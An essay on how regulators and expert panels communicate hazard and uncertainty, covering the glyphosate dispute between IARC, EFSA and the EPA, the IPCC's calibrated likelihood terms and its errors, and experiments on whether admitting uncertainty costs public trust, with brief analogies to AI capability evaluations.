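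Suppose chemical A gives cancer to one in ten people who handle it, but only 20 workers ever handle it, so it causes about two cases. Chemical B gives cancer to one in 10,000 people who drink it in their water, but 50 million people do, so it causes about 5,000 cases. A is 1,000 times as dangerous to each person exposed, but B causes 2,500 times as many cases. IARC would put both in its top category if the evidence on both were solid.

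Exposure to glyphosate varies just as much. A later court opinion, *NRDC v. EPA* (Friedland, 2022), gives the EPA's figures. The agency put the highest potential human exposure at 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while tumours in rats and mice generally appeared at about 1,000 milligrams or more, roughly 140 times as much. But researchers who pooled studies of people exposed to glyphosate, mostly through farm work, found that they were 30 to 50% more likely to develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. About 20 in 1,000 Americans get this cancer at some point. If glyphosate caused the whole difference, 26 to 30 in 1,000 exposed people would get it. That increase would matter a great deal to farmers, but it is weak evidence about the risk from traces in bread.

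In 2016 a panel run jointly by WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. This did not contradict WHO's earlier answer, because the two answers were to different questions.

IARC disagreed with EFSA and the EPA about whether glyphosate is a carcinogenic hazard. EFSA concluded that it is "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans", as quoted in Nature News (2015), and the EPA's label, "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", also belongs to the hazard step of its assessment. Specialists quoted by Lincoln Daily News also explained the clash between IARC and EFSA by saying that both were probably right in their own contexts, which is too generous given their disagreement about hazard.

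### Company studies and published studies

Regulators make companies test their own pesticides. The regulators can read the full reports, but for a long time outsiders mostly could not. IARC uses only public evidence, so that independent scientists can check it. As a result, the European reviewers had five usable long-term animal studies that IARC's panel did not consider. Both policies are defensible. A study that outsiders cannot examine deserves less trust, but ignoring a well-run study because it is confidential can lead to the wrong answer.

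Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the tests for genetic damage that the EPA or IARC had cited.

| Substance tested | Company tests with a positive result | Published tests with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 | 35 of 52 |
| Commercial products | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 |

Chance cannot explain gaps this wide, but bias is only one other possible explanation. More than half the company tests used a standard method that looks for mutations in bacteria, while 27 of the 29 tests that looked directly for DNA damage from pure glyphosate came from the published literature. Academic journals also tend to prefer positive results. Benbrook has served as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. The count alone isn't enough to tell which body of work is closer to the truth.

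Making the studies public would help more than counting them. In 2019 an EU court ordered EFSA to release unpublished glyphosate studies, and since 2021 EU law has generally required it to publish the studies companies submit.

### Pure glyphosate and the product in the bottle

Farmers spray commercial products that combine glyphosate with other ingredients, such as detergent-like chemicals that help it get into leaves. EFSA (2015) assessed glyphosate alone and left the products to national authorities. EFSA thought the other ingredients probably caused the DNA damage seen with some products. IARC assessed both pure glyphosate and the products, and it rejected that explanation because it judged the evidence of DNA damage "strong" for pure glyphosate too.

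EU law requires an answer for each ingredient because regulators have to know which one to ban, so IARC's answer was of limited use to them. EFSA's was of limited use to farmers, who want to know about Roundup.

### Different rules for weighing the same evidence

The agencies also disagreed about studies they had both seen, partly because they chose different statistical tests. For example, suppose four groups of 50 mice receive no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and develop 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours. A pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated group. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0 against 4 about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. A trend test checks whether tumours rise with dose across all four groups. Chance alone would produce a rise this steep only about 2% of the time, so the same data meet the standard.

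IARC relied on significant trends in two mouse studies. EFSA's reviewers dismissed them, partly because the tumours appeared at doses high enough to make the animals ill in other ways. IARC replied that cancers had appeared without such toxicity, and that some were rare in untreated mice.

The regulators reasonably worried about false alarms. The EU review covered nine long-term rat studies. If each had examined ten kinds of tumour in both sexes, that would make 180 comparisons, and about nine would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if glyphosate were harmless. A real effect should turn up repeatedly in similar studies, and the European reviewers did not think that had happened.

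The human evidence was equally hard to interpret. Most of the studies that found a link relied on people with and without lymphoma recalling what they had used years earlier, and people who are ill may try harder to remember. The Agricultural Health Study instead followed more than 50,000 American farmers and other pesticide users, and found no link. IARC's panel thought this study had not yet run long enough to outweigh the others.

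In the EU's own review, all but one of the national experts agreed that the evidence did not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The exception was Sweden's Sten Flodström, who had the same files as the others. He told reporters that glyphosate was possibly carcinogenic and "probably in my opinion", according to BakeryandSnacks' *Glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, says EFSA* (2015).

### The 2022 ruling against the EPA

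In 2015 the EPA's research office disagreed with the pesticide office's "not likely" label, and in 2016 a panel of outside scientists split over it. The pesticide office changed very little in response. In January 2020 the EPA issued an interim decision that glyphosate posed no risks to human health.

Farmworker and environmental groups sued, and in June 2022 three federal appeals judges in California threw out the health part of the decision. The EPA had written that a conclusion about lymphoma "cannot be determined based on the available evidence", but its own guidelines reserve the "not likely" label for cases where the data are "robust for deciding that there is no basis for human hazard concern". Judge Friedland wrote in the court's opinion that the agency could not use that label when it couldn't tell whether there was a risk.

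The judges found two other faults relevant to the disagreement with IARC. Under the guidelines, a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise comparison is enough to reject chance as the explanation, but the EPA had discounted tumour increases that were significant only in the trend test. It had also dismissed high-dose tumours because people never receive such doses. Exposure belongs to a later step of the assessment, so the agency had included part of its risk assessment in its answer about hazard.

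The ruling left glyphosate on sale and did not find that it causes cancer. The EPA withdrew the whole interim decision that September and promised to finish its review in 2026, according to AgWeb's *EPA*.

### Lawsuits, a ghostwritten review and a missing study

IARC's classification led tens of thousands of people with lymphoma to sue Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. Monsanto lost the first three trials. California's law relies heavily on IARC's classifications, and the state added glyphosate to its list of carcinogens in 2017, though federal courts blocked the warning labels that would normally follow. IARC's panel had not weighed these legal consequences when it made its finding about hazard.

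The lawsuits also made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, so that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled "Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000" this way. That review by three outside scientists found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and it had become one of the most cited papers on glyphosate.

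The emails became public in 2017, but the journal did not retract the review until November 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes formally complained. The journal's editor objected to the hidden role of Monsanto's staff and to the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had credited Monsanto's scientists.

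In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues want the review reinstated because nobody has shown that its science was wrong. Several work for chemical companies or consultancies, but they have a point. The retraction isn't evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, and regulators could read the underlying studies for themselves. But readers had valued the review as an outside opinion, which it wasn't if the email is accurate.

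In June 2017 Reuters reported that Blair, who chaired IARC's panel, had known of newer, unpublished results from the Agricultural Health Study that showed no link with cancer. Blair accepted that they would have made the "probably" classification less likely, according to Genetic Literacy Project, a website that generally defends pesticides and is hostile to IARC. IARC published replies to Reuters and complained of "orchestrated actions" against its credibility. The panel had followed IARC's rule against using unpublished data, but the rule excluded results that Blair himself thought important, and IARC could have told readers that they were coming. The results, published later in 2017, showed no overall link with lymphoma. A 2019 analysis that included them still found a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed people.

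### The Supreme Court and the EPA in 2026

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto against John Durnell, a Missouri man who had won $1.25 million after blaming Roundup for his cancer. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that if the EPA has approved a pesticide's label without a cancer warning, nobody can sue under state law because the warning is missing. Bayer expects the ruling to end most of the existing claims. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the ruling "leaves Durnell without a remedy", News From The States reported.

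The justices were deciding who controls the label, not whether glyphosate causes cancer. Oddly, the approved label now protects Monsanto from these claims, although judges had thrown out the EPA's latest health assessment in 2022 and the agency had not finished a new one. The verdict, permission to sell under that label, still stands without the finding that was supposed to support it. Center for Food Safety (2026), one of the groups that won the 2022 case, had raised this problem in a brief to the court.

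The EPA expects to complete the new assessment in late 2026, according to its *Glyphosate* page. In March, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised that "dedicated career scientists" would carry out the review (Shin, 2026, *Lee Zeldin says he won’t influence EPA’s glyphosate review*). A month earlier, President Trump had told his agriculture secretary to encourage the production and use of glyphosate. This was a risk management decision made before the risk assessment was ready, and it will make a favourable assessment harder to believe even if no one interferes with the scientists.

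Bayer has removed glyphosate from Roundup for home gardens and says it did so "exclusively to manage litigation risk" (Savage, 2026, *Bayer won its Roundup case*). Farmers, who use far more glyphosate, can still buy it.

### What a clearer question would have settled

Stating the question more plainly could have prevented much of the public alarm and some of the accusations of bad faith. Each agency could have opened with separate answers on residues in food, years of spraying, and whether very high doses cause tumours in animals. Shoppers would then have learned that no agency had found a cancer risk from normal residues in food. Farmers would have learned that the evidence on lymphoma was unsettled, as the EPA itself wrote in a paper that concluded glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer.

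Scientists disagreed about whether the mouse tumours were due to chance, how much weight confidential studies deserve, and whether one large study of farmers outweighs several smaller ones. Clearer questions would not have settled these disagreements, which have continued. In 2025 Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported tumours in rats given doses as low as the daily intake the EU considers acceptable. In September 2026 the risk committee of the EU's chemicals agency reviewed the study and kept its view that glyphosate should not be classified as a carcinogen, according to Food Safety Magazine.

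Reports of dangerous abilities in AI models can lead readers to the same mistake. AISI's Zero Energy test, for instance, measured a hazard. The danger to the public also depends on how many criminals can get past a model's safeguards and how well their targets defend themselves. Suppose one model succeeds in 90% of attacks, but only 50 vetted testers can use it without safeguards. Another succeeds in 1%, but anyone can download it, and criminals use it for 100,000 attacks. The weaker model would cause about 1,000 break-ins, while the stronger one might cause none.

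## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty

Readers could easily mistake IARC's "probably carcinogenic" for a statement of odds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, tries to prevent such misreadings by publishing a scale that ties each term to a range of probabilities, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. In experiments, most people misread the terms anyway. The scale also did not prevent the panel's two best-known failures, a false date for the melting of Himalayan glaciers and a sea level forecast that left out rapid ice loss.

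### How the panel writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the panel in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Every five to eight years, three groups of volunteer scientists assess the published literature on the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. The panel does no research of its own. Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 other contributors for the 2013 physical science report.

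Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer each comment in writing, and the panel later publishes the answers, according to the IPCC (2024). Governments then meet with the authors and must approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the much longer underlying report as a whole.

The panel's principles say its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". The panel often does this by making conditional statements. In a 2018 report that governments had requested, it found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It did not say that governments should choose that limit. Many newspapers still reported the finding as a warning that the world had 12 years left.

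This neutrality is incomplete, because someone has to choose which futures to model. Many of the 1.5°C scenarios assumed that people would later remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, which makes slower emissions cuts today look more acceptable. But a conditional finding still leaves the choice of goal to governments, and it gives them much more information than a list of measurements would.

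### Likelihood and confidence

The panel has used calibrated terms since its 2001 report. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules, which use two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence.

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
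| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC reports may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is also "likely", although a reader would expect the report to use the stronger term.

Confidence measures how much author teams trust a finding, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula converts the two ratings into a level. The guidance warns against reading confidence as a probability. In the panel's 2007 report, "very high confidence" meant at least a nine in ten chance of being right, which made the confidence scale easy to confuse with the probability scale.

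The authors choose a scale based on how much they know. If they understand a process poorly, they should report only the evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, medium agreement". If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they can add a confidence level. If they can give a range, they should attach a probability to it where possible. They should give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. They must never use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

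These rules let experts report deep uncertainty without inventing a number. Under the panel's rules, AISI's directors would have had to rate the evidence and the expert agreement behind their November 2026 warning, and readers would have learned more from those ratings than from five hedges.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discussion, because experts who talk before making their own estimates tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Each chapter must contain a "traceable account" of how its authors got from the evidence to the wording.

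### How one sentence came to say "extremely likely"

The panel's 2013 report found it "extremely likely" that human activity had caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. To reach that finding, researchers used climate models to work out the pattern of warming each possible cause would produce. Greenhouse gases, for instance, warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, while a brighter sun would warm both. The researchers then calculated which mixture of patterns best matched the observations, and how much warming natural variation could have added.

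The world had warmed by about 0.65°C. The IPCC put the human contribution at 0.7°C, with a "likely" range of 0.6 to 0.8. Half the observed warming is about 0.33°C, far below that range. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the human share was under half is roughly one in 5,000, which would justify "virtually certain". The IPCC chose the weaker "extremely likely" to leave room for errors the statistics could not capture, such as a flaw shared by all the models.

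When governments discussed the sentence in Stockholm that September, they replaced "human influence on climate" with a longer phrase about greenhouse gases and other human causes, but did not change the probability.

The sentence is very safe because it claims so little. The best estimate was that people had caused about all of the warming, but "more than half" was far more certain than "all". The summary gave readers both the cautious claim and the best estimate.

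A fixed scale also lets readers follow a finding over time. The panel called the human role in most of the recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal", a word outside the scale, because its guidance lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

### What readers think the words mean

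In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the scale. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest probabilities the sentence could mean.

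One group saw only the sentences. A second could also look up the panel's table at any time. A third saw the panel's percentage range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The table below combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another.

| Term | Panel's meaning | Median answer, words only | Median answer, with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
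| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and without percentages the typical reader did not distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely". A quarter of readers took one "very likely" statement, about past temperatures, to mean less than 70%. Printing percentages in the text cut the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%. Letting readers look up the table helped much less.

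The results for the negative terms probably overstate how badly people understood them. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to balance the test, which produced confusing statements such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Some volunteers may have lost track of the negatives. But that cannot explain the gain from percentages, since every group read the same sentences.

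A later study repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, told the panel that readers in every sample had interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people read the terms as intended, rising to 40% when they also saw percentages. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the panel's scale much more than British readers' did. Percentages made answers in different languages more alike, which matters because the panel writes for readers worldwide.

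Misreadings like these can change decisions. Suppose a flood would do four times as much damage as it costs to prepare for one needlessly. The decision threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. An official who reads "very unlikely" as 33% would prepare, although the term means less than 10% in the IPCC's vocabulary.

Budescu wanted the panel to print percentages every time and to move the boundaries closer to ordinary usage. Moving them raised the share of matching answers from 26% to about 40% in British and Australian samples. But moving the boundaries has two drawbacks that printing percentages doesn't: part of the gain is automatic, because a wider range is easier to match, and new reports would be harder to compare with earlier ones.

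The panel's authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one, Shreekant Gupta, who said the panel should consider the study carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, said that policymakers from 195 countries had not "raised any serious objection" to the existing terms. The lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understand the terms, since people who misread a word usually don't know it. The panel's 2021 summary still gave the percentages in a footnote.

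### The Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

The panel's 2007 report on the effects of climate change made a claim about Himalayan glaciers that no choice of uncertainty term could have fixed. Its chapter on Asia stated that the likelihood of them "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high", and that their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by then. Another sentence in the same section put their area at three million hectares, which is only 30,000 square kilometres.

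The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the campaigning group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. That article reported a remark by an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. The area figures seem to come from a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, which covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. In 2010, Graham Cogley and three other glaciologists calculated that the ice would have to melt 25 times as fast as it had in recent decades to vanish by 2035.

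Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the mistaken passage, but the authors did not deal properly with the comments and the review editors did not make them do so. Late in 2009, an Indian government paper disputed alarming claims about the glaciers, and the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not applied its standards of evidence properly.

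The claim had not appeared in the summary for policymakers, and the panel's general conclusion that glaciers were shrinking was sound. But Pachauri's insult did a lot of harm because it made a sloppy citation look like arrogance. The panel also pointed out, as IISD reported, that no such exercise can be completely free of errors. That is a good reason to have a procedure for correcting them, which the panel lacked.

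In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, a body run by the world's science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported at the end of August. It found the process successful overall but recommended a stronger role for review editors, clear labels on sources that had not been peer-reviewed, a policy on conflicts of interest, and a small executive committee that could act between meetings.

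It also criticised how authors had used the uncertainty scales. The 2007 summary on effects expressed high confidence in some claims that had little evidence behind them, and in others that were too vague to refute. In response, the 2010 guidance requires a traceable account and tells authors not to make findings so general that they lose their meaning.

The panel adopted most of the recommendations over the next two years. Its first decisions included guidance on using literature, a clearer role for review editors and a protocol for correcting errors, under which readers can report mistakes and the panel must respond. It then revised its formal procedures for preparing and reviewing reports (IPCC, 2011).

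### The sea level range of 2007

The report on the physical climate had the opposite problem that year. It projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. The previous range, published in 2001, had gone up to 88 centimetres, so the outlook seemed to have improved.

But the new range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, and the models of the time could not reproduce it. The summary noted this omission in the heading of its table and added that the upper figures would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in line with temperature. It said that larger values were possible, but that scientists understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

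Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues used this case in "The Limits of Consensus" (*Science*, 2007) to argue that the need to agree pushes authors towards numbers everyone can accept, and that the outcomes they leave out may be the ones planners most need to know about. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Oppenheimer and two other researchers went further and suggested that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", partly for fear of seeming alarmist. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) also think the panel's reporting is conservative, and trace this to its openness about uncertainty.

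Later measurements of sea level support the charge. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2012 that the sea had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with about 2 millimetres in the panel's central projections. British planners also needed more than the 2007 range, so in 2009 government scientists produced a separate extreme scenario of 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres of sea level rise for people designing flood defences.

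Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report, and four colleagues replied that the report had stated the gap openly. The panel assesses published research, and none of it provided a basis for a number. An invented upper bound would have been worse than a missing one, as the glacier episode soon showed.

The panel's temperature projections are also evidence against a general bias towards caution. Its 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. Warming over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the report had assumed. The 2035 date was also an overstatement.

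So the charge seems right about unlikely disasters but doubtful about central estimates. Consensus was also only part of the cause in 2007. The authors agreed that they could not quantify rapid ice loss, but they still printed a range with a precise upper figure, and most people would quote that range without its heading. A table with no upper figure, or with "59 or more", would have been harder to misread.

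The panel did better in 2021. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100 for very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. It marked that figure "low confidence". An engineer building a nuclear power station on the coast still has to take it into account, even though someone building a garden wall could ignore it.

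### What governments change

The line-by-line sessions usually take a week. De Pryck watched several and describes in *Governmental Approval* how delegates propose changes while the authors sit on a podium and judge whether each one fits the underlying report. If delegates can't agree, the chair sends them to a side room with some of the authors. As a last resort they can record a disagreement in a footnote or delete the sentence.

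Authors can veto text they consider inaccurate, as Live Science notes. They have no matching power to keep an accurate sentence in. Delegates who cannot make the summary false can therefore still make it silent, and most of the documented damage is of this kind:

- In 2014 governments removed a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, because it bore on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. A paragraph on how well the earlier Kyoto Protocol had worked caused a similar fight. Some authors said the result was a summary *by* policymakers.
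- Later in 2014 a paragraph on climate justice came close to deletion. The authors threatened to resign, and delegates found a compromise the next day.
- In 2023 Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not go in, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

Governments have also softened wording. In 1995 the authors wanted to report an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. After Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, the summary called it "discernible". The difference is hard to measure because neither word had a fixed meaning. Calibrated terms make such softening harder. A delegate who wants to change "extremely likely" to "likely" is asking the authors to lower their minimum probability from 95% to 66%, and the authors can ask what evidence justifies that.

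De Pryck found that most government comments made the text clearer, and some forced authors to replace abstract statements with ones an official could use. The process does politicize the summary, mainly through omission, but outsiders can detect what is missing by comparing the summary with the full chapters, which are not negotiated line by line. A White House instruction to CAISI to stop publishing leaves outsiders with nothing to compare.

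Approval makes it harder for governments to go back on what they have agreed to, which is the argument for it, but they can still distance themselves from the findings. The United States approved the summary of the 1.5°C report in 2018, then had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate talks two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

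Courts have held governments to the science more firmly. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure was the low end of a 25–40% range in the panel's 2007 report, which the government had accepted as a basis for climate policy. The range was in a chapter that delegates had not negotiated line by line. Such approval probably adds to the panel's standing with ministers, but the court relied on the range without it.

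### The panel in late 2026

On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, the panel has no formal exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer taking part. The United States had already stopped. In March 2025 it missed a full session for the first time since 1988, a few months before its Energy Department published its own climate report. NASA also ended its support for the group assessing ways to cut emissions.

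American scientists are still involved. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions on the next set of reports, though the government had nominated none of them. Universities and charities are helping to pay for their travel. Money is a bigger problem, because the United States had provided about 30% of voluntary contributions in the panel's history and gave nothing in 2025. The United States has also given up its say over the wording of the next summaries, so some of them may be blunter.

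The remaining members disagree more seriously about when to publish. Under the Paris Agreement, countries will review their collective progress in 2028, ending at a climate summit late that year. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports out by then. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They say rushing would weaken the science and leave too little time for review.

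That concern is reasonable for countries with few reviewers, and the authors started work only after their selection in August 2025. Some opponents also say that fitting the reports to the review would be "politicising" science, but delay has political effects too. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that governments considered in October. Two would finish the report on cutting emissions in September or October 2028, and the others in February or July 2029. The summit falls between September and February, so finishing just five months later would mean missing it. Even the fastest timetables would deliver two of the reports after the technical part of the review ends in June 2028.

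The October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a budget and, for the sixth meeting in a row, without a timetable. On 4 December governments agreed a 2027 budget, which averted a partial shutdown, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

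According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If Skea was right, at least one report will now miss the summit. Governments that wanted this outcome could bring it about without changing the scientific content, because the panel's timetable also requires consensus.

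## Experiments on whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The IPCC states how uncertain it is about almost every finding, but many officials leave out their doubts for fear of alarming people or losing their trust. *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication*, a study based on interviews with experts, reports that public messages about Covid omitted airborne transmission and the R-number (how many people each infected person goes on to infect). The experts believed that raising such uncertain topics could make the risk seem larger. Experiments give this fear little support when officials express uncertainty as a numerical range, but more when officials offer only vague doubts or experts openly disagree.

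### Ranges and vague warnings

The most thorough test is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments in Britain with about 5,800 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

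| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, while the verbal statement lowered both. When the researchers pooled their first four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. If the answers follow a bell curve, there is a 54% chance that a random person who saw the estimate alone would trust the number more than a random person who saw the range, and a 65% chance that they would trust it more than someone who read the verbal statement. If there were no difference, the chance would be 50%. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number, while the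 verbal statement lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

The verbal statement also gave people less information, since "somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of 1% or 20%. People who read it thought the number was much more uncertain than people who saw the range did, so it was fairly sensible for them to trust it less.

The fourth experiment used migration figures and a sample of 1,050 people chosen to match the British population. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they did not react differently to the uncertainty than others did. The fifth ran on the BBC News website, where readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Neither addition measurably changed trust in the figure or the statisticians. However, the 1,531 respondents chose to take part, and about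 three-quarters were men.

A later experiment with 10,519 people produced much the same result for Covid statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that giving a range might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

These results should reassure a press officer who worries about losing trust, but they don't show that readers use the range well. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width, people judged the number about equally uncertain. Many readers might treat the interval for Kimi K3's success rate, under 1% to about 45%, much like one a quarter as wide unless someone explained that ten attempts are too few to give a useful estimate. Uncertainty never significantly raised trust in these experiments, so an evaluator should not publish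 ranges to gain trust.

### Sea level and storm surges

Lauren Howe and colleagues surveyed 1,174 American adults and found that giving a range with a prediction increased trust in scientists (Stanford News, *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, 2019). Some people read that the sea would rise about 4 feet in the next century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those given the range.

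Half the people in the survey also read that storm surges would make the damage worse in ways nobody could predict. Adding this to the full range eliminated the gain, and the share of people with high trust fell to 4.9 points below the share among those who saw only the 4-foot estimate. Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with "predictable bounds" and avoid overwhelming the public with uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

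That advice relies on a shaky result. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, so a gap of 4.9 points could easily be due to chance. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) records the benefit of the range as statistically significant and the effect after the storm surge message as not significant. The message was also frightening. It described seas surging as high as 20 feet and suddenly flooding cities, according to Giesbrecht's *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*. The message made no difference when people had read only the single estimate, or the estimate with a worst case, which is odd if admitting the unknown is what puts people off.

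Even if the result is right, leaving out the surge would be a mistake. The IPCC's 2007 sea level range excluded faster ice flow, and people who planned around its upper figure could have built their flood defences too low. Forecasters who gain trust by leaving out the worst danger will probably lose it if that danger occurs.

### Measurement error and open disagreement

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants. The results looked contradictory until the reviewers sorted the experiments by the kind of uncertainty participants had read about.

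| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effect on belief and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A range of 7–15 cm, or a 65% chance | Positive or none |
| Consensus | Experts or studies contradict each other | Often negative, never positive overall |
| Deficient | "More research is still needed" | Mixed |
| Scientific | Today's best knowledge may change | Few studies, mixed |

The review's main finding is the contrast between technical uncertainty and disagreement. The contrast makes sense, because disagreement is the only kind of uncertainty that shows people some experts think the claim is wrong. A range suggests that the experts at least know how far off they might be.

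The table slightly understates the risk of admitting technical uncertainty. One reviewed paper, from 1995, found that ranges raised trust but made the source seem less expert, and the British experiments found small losses of trust in the number itself. The evidence against admitting disagreement is weaker than it looks. Gustafson and Rice list 17 publications in which disagreement had a negative effect, but only four record an overall fall in credibility. Many of the others found that people became less sure of the claim or correctly concluded from the disagreement that scientists were less certain about it.

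Gustafson and Rice's earlier experiment, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Only disagreement did any harm, and only when the subject was climate change, not labels on genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Many of the other experiments in the review were small and used students, so some of their results may not hold up.

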